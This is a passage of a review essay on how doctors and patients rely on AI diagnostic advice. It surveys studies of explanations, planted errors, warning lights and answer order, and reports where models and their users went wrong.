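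Spitzer and colleagues give the example of a woman with melanoma of the eye. She had been blind in that eye for years and now had a mass there, masses in her liver and damage to her spine. The step-by-step answer connected her long blindness with a tumor that had started in the eye, and it reached the right diagnosis. But it also described the removal of the eye as "pathological confirmation", although the case didn't include the laboratory findings. The list of diagnoses put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma.

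The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the radiologists' gains in percentage points.

| Format | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

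Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw only its answer, and 9.7 points higher (3.2 to 16.3) than those who saw a list of five options. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors notice and correct GPT-4's errors. They suspect that the list had the opposite effect because five options look complete, so people stop thinking of others.

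That would be a problem for Herrewijnen and colleagues, who want models to give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. But the list in the eye case gave no evidence against its first choice, so it was not balanced.

### Where the improvement came from

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer, so the reasoning did not help them catch more errors than a bare answer did. Most of its advantage came from cases in which GPT-4 was right. The bare answers were right 75% of the time, and radiologists followed the right ones at most 90.1% of the time. The step-by-step answers were right 80% of the time, and radiologists followed the right ones at least 90.8% of the time. Correct advice therefore produced

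- at most 0.75 × 0.901 = 67.6% correct diagnoses with bare answers
- at least 0.80 × 0.908 = 72.6% with step-by-step reasoning.

That accounts for at least 5 of the 7.2 points.

Part of the advantage arose because GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked to reason. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94% with reasoning, 90% with a bare answer and 96% with a list. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which GPT-4's help mattered more. A separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favored step-by-step reasoning. The format may therefore have some effect of its own, perhaps by making right answers easier to accept.

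Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). If they had used the reasoning to test the diagnosis, wrong reasoning should have made them less likely to follow it. They may instead have compared the diagnosis directly with the images, which would also explain why they rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses with or without detailed reasoning.

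The figures for wrong diagnoses come from very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases when it reasoned step by step and five when it gave a bare answer, and the first item was wrong in seven of its lists. Some of the errors in the lists may have been harder to spot, which would make the 80% look worse than it is. The bare answers still averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step ones, and some mentioned the findings that supported the diagnosis. The radiologists could also take as long as they liked, which few can do at work.

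### Heat maps that showed the mistake

Before language models became common in clinics, a harder test had already shown that biased AI could mislead clinicians even when they saw image explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI model rated the likelihood of each, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

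The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
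| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With a biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the table's figures are rounded), but the uncertainty range was from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better. The maps may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't restore the lost accuracy. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have.

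Jabbour told the same outlet that the team had made the mistakes obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. She thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A developer checking whether the model relies on shortcuts might see a highlighted bone and realize that something is wrong, but a clinician might assume the model has found something there that they missed.

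### Patients and doctors who saw the same kinds of explanation

People without medical training are less likely to notice a bad reason. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), 623 members of the public judged whether photos showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier correctly labelled 10 of the 12 photos each person saw. Some people got only its prediction and confidence. Others also got a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points.

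| What people saw | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, although their extra harm compared with a prediction alone was only just statistically significant. In one explanation, people read that the two halves of a harmless mole didn't match, a standard warning sign of melanoma. People also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

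Whether the written explanations raised average accuracy depends on how often the classifier was right. Compared with a bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If a is the share of right predictions, the net effect is

4.8a − 6.5(1 − a)

which is positive if the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment it was right 83% of the time, so the explanations added about 2.9 points on average. A hospital that measured only the average would conclude that they worked, even though they made people more likely to believe a wrong answer. If each error caused by following the classifier did five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the classifier would have to be right about 87% of the time for the explanations to be worthwhile.

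The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photos. The AI's wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation they saw. The lead author told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and a physician who would have been wrong anyway can copy the classifier's mistake without lowering her score. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

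Written explanations also gave physicians the smallest improvement, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for a prediction alone, although this difference could be due to chance. The AI's answers also swayed some physicians. Xu and colleagues counted how many physicians were right only on photos the classifier also got right. Among physicians with written explanations, this share was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

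### Small average gains

The skin study, published in *Nature Medicine*, is one experiment among many. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies.

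Explanations can have larger effects than the average gain suggests, because opposing effects partly cancel out. In the mole experiment, the average gain of about three points combined changes of five and six points in opposite directions. Readers can't tell whether this happened in studies that report only the average.

Reviews of medical AI have found few studies that tested whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 34 studies that measured how explanations affected decisions, and 23 of them reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety. Two of those found that explanations improved it, two found that they made it worse, one found mixed effects, and one found no effect. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies. Only two had shown explanations to users,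 and none had tested whether the explanations changed clinical decisions.

Doctors' opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* compared decision trees, highlighted text, tables and flowcharts in an experiment with 22 physicians. The physicians trusted and preferred highlighted text, but the researchers detected no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. With so few participants, they could easily have missed one. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated its three formats as similarly helpful, even though their accuracy differed by format.

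Citations may also persuade physicians without helping them catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77% when it had one. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and only 35% with one.

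The comparison used different answers with and without citations, so it doesn't show that the citations caused the difference. A wrong answer that some source supports may also be a more reasonable mistake. Still, the result is a warning for people who want checkable answers, because a citation may reassure a doctor who never opens it. Model-written explanations can have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, though the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

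### What makes a wrong answer look wrong

An explanation helps someone catch errors only if it looks different to her when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a specialist compares each explanation with the patient. She finds nothing wrong with 95% of the explanations for right answers and 40% of those for wrong ones. If an explanation passes her check, the chance that the answer is right rises to

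(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 90%

If the explanation fails the check, the chance that the answer is right drops to 25%. Now suppose a patient reads the same explanations and finds nothing wrong with 90% of the ones for wrong answers. For him, an explanation that passes raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to 81%. If it makes him 95% sure, he would be better off without it.

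Expertise helps because it makes bad reasons easier to recognize. A dermatologist knows that some harmless moles are asymmetrical, so she gives less weight to an explanation that cites asymmetry. But medical expertise isn't always enough, as Jabbour and colleagues' study showed. The clinicians in it knew what pneumonia looks like but probably had little practice telling a good heat map from a bad one.

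The kind of explanation also matters, because some explanations are easier to check than others. This may be why some laypeople benefit from explanations of wrong answers. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople read radiology reports with help from an AI. When they and the AI were both wrong at first, seeing the AI's explanation moved them towards the right answer. They may have been able to compare the explanation with the report, which is easier than judging the border of a mole.

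To learn what a bad explanation looks like, people also have to find out which answers were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that seeing the correct answer after each case helps people judge an AI's advice, and that explanations may help them learn when to rely on it. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home, so she can go years without realizing that an explanation was misleading.

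Many current models make fewer mistakes than the GPT-4 of early 2024, so persuasive explanations would now raise average accuracy more, but they would still make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

### A false reason can still help

A doctor can check what an explanation says about a patient even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model recommends the full dose of an antibiotic and gives normal kidney function as the reason, when it really chose the dose because the doctor had mentioned it in her question. She looks up the patient's kidney test from yesterday, sees a poor result and lowers the dose.

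The heat maps for the biased model correctly showed that it was using irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but clinicians still followed the model.

This kind of check works only if the stated reason is false or doesn't support the advice. A model can give true reasons but omit the most important fact, as the agent did when it quoted a patient's real blood results in a plan for the wrong adrenal disease.

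A clinician who checks one answer also learns little about whether the next will be right. Bolla and colleagues imagine a medical student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right, and a doctor who checks that reason against a typical patient will agree with it. But the student will be wrong about a patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in a heart tracing. To decide whether to rely on the student for other patients, the doctor needs to know how the student really reaches his answers, or how often he has been right about similar patients.

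## How far do clinicians and patients follow wrong advice?

A doctor who knew how often a model was right about similar patients would still have to notice when it was wrong about her current patient. Hospital records rarely show how often doctors catch these errors, because nobody has marked which answers were wrong. Researchers therefore plant errors in a model's advice and measure how much damage the errors do.

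### Errors planted in a model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could read GPT-4o's recommendation for each case or ignore it and use their normal references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

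The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains that physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing the next steps. Those who got only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who got some flawed ones. Scores for the top diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%.

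The trial, since published in *NEJM AI*, reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which is larger than the raw difference of 11.6 (84.9 minus 73.3). An adjusted estimate usually allows for differences between cases and between physicians, which subtraction ignores, and this can widen the gap. For example, flawed advice might lower scores by 14 points on every case, while physicians with sound advice score 90% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones. If half of their cases are easy, they average 80%. If the other group happens to complete more easy cases, say 62%, it averages 68.4% (0.62 × 76 + 0.38 × 56). The raw difference is then 11.6 points, although the flawed advice lowered scores by 14. The imbalance in the trial may have been of another kind.

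Both figures probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the adjusted loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect physicians who didn't consult it, those who read a wrong recommendation lost about 40 points on average. This estimate is rough, but it is more relevant to a hospital than the average loss of 14 points.

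Wrong advice still misled physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it. A later trial tested whether warning signals would protect physicians better.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. According to the review, the fluent prose of language models plausibly makes people more likely to accept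 wrong advice, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Would they have made the same mistake anyway?

Every physician in Qazi and colleagues' trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how they would have scored without it. If they would have scored 75% alone, sound advice raised their scores by about ten points and flawed advice lowered them by about two. If they would have scored 85%, sound advice had no effect and flawed advice lowered their scores by about twelve points.

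Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise another objection in their reply to the trial. They argue that wrong information from any source affects doctors in a similar way. A doctor who reads "known gout" in a referral letter may also stop considering an infected joint, and nobody would call that automation bias.

A trial could settle this by giving some physicians the same flawed recommendations but telling them that a colleague wrote them. If their scores fell as much as those of physicians who thought the text came from ChatGPT, the problem would be wrong information in general. Another group should get no recommendations, to show how much the errors lower scores compared with working alone. The remedy may depend on the result, because teaching doctors to be suspicious of AI won't help much if they are too trusting of anything that looks like a finished diagnosis.

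Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included the missing comparison with doctors working alone. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. An assistant, also built on GPT-4o, listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The researchers showed physicians these suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and hid them in the other 120 to see how often physicians made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

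When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where they could see the suggestion and 19 of the 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Most of the apparent overreliance may therefore have been mistakes that physicians would have made anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from 3 points lower to 37 points higher, so seeing the wrong suggestion may have had no effect or a very large one.

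The hidden suggestions are an imperfect baseline, because the assistant had only the conversation to work from. If a physician suspected migraine and asked only about migraine, the conversation would contain little evidence of anything else, and the physician and the assistant would tend to make the same mistake.

Overall, after adjustment, physicians included the right diagnosis among their three answers more often with the assistant (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%). But the physicians without it weren't allowed to look anything up, which favored the assistant in the comparison. One of the three researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

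Physicians gained the most from the assistant on the hardest quarter of cases (44 points) and did 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. Some of this pattern is probably an artifact of how the researchers defined difficulty. They counted a case as hard if physicians without the assistant often got it wrong, so a case those physicians missed through bad luck would count as hard and make the assistant look more useful than it was. A case they got right by luck would count as easy and make the assistant look less useful than it was.

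### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors in these experiments didn't find out what happened to the patients. In real life they sometimes do, and might learn from the results that a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors, recruited through an online survey platform.

Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but these labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or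 without it. At the end, participants rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

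Following the label at first was reasonable, since the disease was new and participants had no other information. But it limited what they could learn, because a participant who treated nearly everyone in a group had few untreated patients to compare them with. In the second experiment, a typical participant gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Of the seven or so who didn't get it, about five recovered. The two recovery rates are the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment are more noticeable than five without it.

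This casts doubt on the idea that doctors will learn from experience when to rely on an AI. These participants got feedback after every patient, far more than most doctors get, and still rated a useless drug at 67.6 for the patients the AI favored. Their opinions of AI didn't predict how closely they followed the labels in the first experiment, so a hospital probably couldn't identify the doctors most at risk by asking them how much they trust AI.

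As in Qazi and colleagues' trial, nobody in these experiments saw labels from another source. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, an earlier paper from the same line of research, found a similar pattern in members of the public. Vinas and colleagues write that they added the description of the labels as AI-based for their own experiments. The similar pattern favors Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's interpretation, although the participants also differed. The task also left out everything a doctor would normally use to question a label, such as the patient's history and the doctor's own knowledge of the disease.

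### What happens when patients ask

Believing a model's mistakes is only one way that people without medical training can fail to benefit from it. In Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, as if they were the patient. They chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

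When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

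The conversations show where the information got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss happened because people didn't tell the models enough. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

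The rest of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models did so in about two-thirds of conversations, but at most about a third of participants' answers included a relevant condition. Participants had little way of knowing which suggestions to accept, so this gap is not clear evidence of underreliance. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

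Overreliance is a different failure, and one pair of conversations shows how it could happen. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who followed the second advice could die. Another participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But the main results don't show how many wrong answers came from following bad advice, so the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% doesn't measure overreliance.

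The scoring may also have widened that gap. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap between models and users was much smaller for choosing the right level of care, where everyone gave one answer.

Neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of their users succeeded on the same condition. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its success on a given problem didn't predict how well people would do. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only with simulated patients could easily miss these failures.

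The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested how well five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. The models were 6.4 points more accurate when the researchers wrote the cases as a patient's messages than when they used an exam format that didn't let the models ask questions. This suggests exam-style tests can also make models look worse than they are. No real patients took part, so the result doesn't show whether people would give these models the right information or act on their advice.

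People may also be poor judges of the advice itself. Digital Health Insights reports on an MIT experiment in which people read answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They preferred the AI's answers, even when those contained errors. The AI was GPT-3, according to JikGuard's *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors*, so even an old model could write wrong answers that people liked. But people who prefer an answer on a screen may not act on it when they are ill.

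### Good advice that goes unused

The best-known evidence that doctors use models too little comes from late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases and an hour to work on them. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

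Some physicians probably ignored advice that was better than their own judgment, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one with patients. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case and carefully refined instructions, while the physicians wrote their own questions. A physician who asked only what a test result meant may never have seen the answer that scored 92%. The scoring also gave points for writing out findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model does quickly but a doctor with an hour for six cases may skip. To measure underreliance, the researchers would have had to show physicians GPT-4's full answer and count how often they rejected it when it was right.

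The figure for GPT-4 alone is also uncertain, because it comes from only three attempts at the six cases. Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, with an interval from 2 to 30 points.

Later trials have been more encouraging. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a trial in *Nature Medicine* in which physicians with access to a model did better on several patient care tasks than those without, and spent more time on the cases. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, where suggestions appeared on screen unprompted, physicians matched correct suggestions in 52% of all consultations when they could see them and 39% when they couldn't. For wrong suggestions, the figures were 21% and 16%. Physicians with the assistant did about as well as the assistant alone, so it isn't clear that they either wasted its advice or added to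 it.

Cusacovich and colleagues read the recent literature as suggesting that training and a well-designed workflow may matter more than access to a model. This fits Goh and colleagues' physicians and Bean and colleagues' patients, who had access to the models but often didn't get the best answer out of them. However, a system that shows every doctor its answer will make both good and bad advice harder to overlook.

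Records from working clinics show both problems. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial fully followed only about a fifth of the model's most serious warnings, yet in the earlier review of Kenyan records, many of the model's harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. Neither result measures reliance cleanly, because some of the warnings that clinicians didn't follow may have been wrong or irrelevant, and some of the harmful recommendations may have matched what the clinician already planned. A clinic could check whether clinicians change their plans after seeing the model's comments by saving each plan beforehand.

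### Losing the skill to notice

Doctors can reject wrong advice only if they know enough to recognize it, and they may lose some of that knowledge if they no longer practice without help. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four centers in Poland. It involved software that marks suspicious areas on live video, not a language model. Before the centers introduced the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, the rate in colonoscopies done without it was 22.4%. If the patients were similar, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000 than before.

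Critics object to the study's before-and-after design. It compared different patients at different times, so other changes at the centers could have lowered the detection rate. If the workload grew, for example, doctors who were rushing would miss more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI.

Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skills but paid less attention on days without it because they had got used to its help. In that case, the effect might wear off quickly. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then follow both groups working without it for long enough to see whether any difference disappeared.

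It's also unclear how far the finding applies to language models. Spotting an adenoma takes a trained eye and constant attention, while working out a diagnosis takes longer and draws on more kinds of knowledge. An experienced doctor who uses a model only for difficult cases still diagnoses many patients without it. A trainee who asks a model about every patient may never learn to diagnose without one, and a before-and-after study wouldn't detect this because it measures the loss of existing skills.

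## What reduces overreliance?

A trainee who asks a model about every patient could still learn to diagnose if something made her question its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that show how certain the model is. Hospitals can also change when the advice appears, which tasks the model may do, and who is accountable for the decision.

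Most studies of these remedies measure only overreliance or underreliance, or an average that combines them.

### Warning signals

The most direct evidence comes from a second trial by the team that had misled physicians with 20 hours of AI training by planting errors in AI advice. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes how 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

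According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists under the same title, the light's color depended on how confident Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rated themselves in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red. GPT-5.1 was helping to grade its own advice, and it may be bad at spotting its own mistakes.

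Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Most of the score depends on the top diagnosis. In the copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026), the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable one earns 9, and any other item, such as a finding that supports a diagnosis, earns at most one. This suggests a total of about 30 points per case. Correcting one wrong top diagnosis would then add 60 percentage points to that case and 10 to the physician's average, so the gain roughly equals three more correct top diagnoses for every four physicians.

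The 7.6-point gain is an average over flawed and error-free cases, so we can't tell from it whether the signals also made physicians doubt good advice. If the signals had no effect on error-free cases, they raised scores on flawed cases by about 15 points. If they lowered scores on error-free cases by 5 points, they must have raised scores on flawed cases by about 20. Half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed, but a hospital's model might be wrong only 5% of the time. At that rate, the signals would raise the average score by about 0.8 points in the first scenario and lower it by about 3.7 in the second.

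A green light on a wrong answer could do more harm than no light. Suppose a doctor normally follows 60% of wrong answers, but follows 30% when they get a red light and 90% when they get a green one. If the light is red for 80% of wrong answers and green for the rest, she follows 42% of them overall (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90), down from 60%. If it is red for fewer than half, she follows more than 60%. The trial's rule makes green lights rare, but most answers may then get an orange light, which doctors could learn to ignore.

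The light's task was probably also easier in the trial than it would be in a hospital. The models that rate the advice have a good chance of detecting an error that researchers plant in a case models can solve. But when a model makes its own mistake on a hard case, other models may make the same one.

Agreement between models can predict correctness, even though Bolla and colleagues found that models often agree on an answer while citing different reasons. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and choose among four wrong options at random. They are both right in 64% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 1%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. But if they share some weaknesses, they might both be right in 70% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 10%, so when they agree, they are right only 88% of the time. A doctor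 can reasonably use agreement to decide how closely to check an answer, but she shouldn't take it as evidence that either model reasoned well.

### Honest uncertainty

The wording of an answer can also show how uncertain the model is. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence, measured by the probabilities they assigned to their answers, with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the models' confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

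This could help a busy doctor decide which answers to check. Under the earlier rule, if checking an answer is worth up to four minutes when 5% of answers are wrong, it is worth up to 16 minutes when an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong.

But the wording can only be as accurate as the model's confidence. In Liu's experiments with a small model, the measures of uncertainty that needed only one run were not much better than chance at identifying wrong answers. If a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, wording that matches that confidence will make the mistake more persuasive. If every answer comes with an expression of doubt, doctors may reject good advice or stop reading the warnings.

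### Should the doctor or the model go first?

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the model's can compare the two. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a Stanford-led study. Seventy US physicians worked on up to six cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to analyze each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on both. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before they answered, while others answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it.

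Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising their answers. The 3-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but did little afterward. Doctors who judge first may therefore stick with their own answers and rely on the model too little.

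The trial doesn't show which order protects doctors from wrong advice, because the researchers didn't plant any errors. The model alone scored 87%, so whichever order made physicians follow it more closely was likely to produce good scores. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the model's analysis raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases but lowered them in 12.

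Answering first causes another problem if the doctor shows her answer to the model. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases and found that the model's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them, and in 3% when it wasn't. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's diagnoses. A doctor could easily mistake the matching list for a second opinion that confirms her own.

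In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the right one. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting didn't get worse. The clinician also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 at its high setting and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro.

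Two precautions helped in these simulations. Telling the three models tested that the clinician was uncertain restored their lost accuracy without losing the benefit of good input. Running the model 20 times and keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut repetition of the potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average, but took 20 times as much computation.

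A simpler precaution is for the doctor to record her answer where the model can't see it, let the model analyze the case, and then compare the two. This may take longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first spent about a minute more per case, though the difference could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was about a minute and a half and no longer looked like chance.

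### Forced reflection

Software can also make people stop and think before they accept an answer, using designs that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Some delay the AI's answer, and others ask people to justify their decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), published before language models were common in clinics, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance more than showing explanations alone did.

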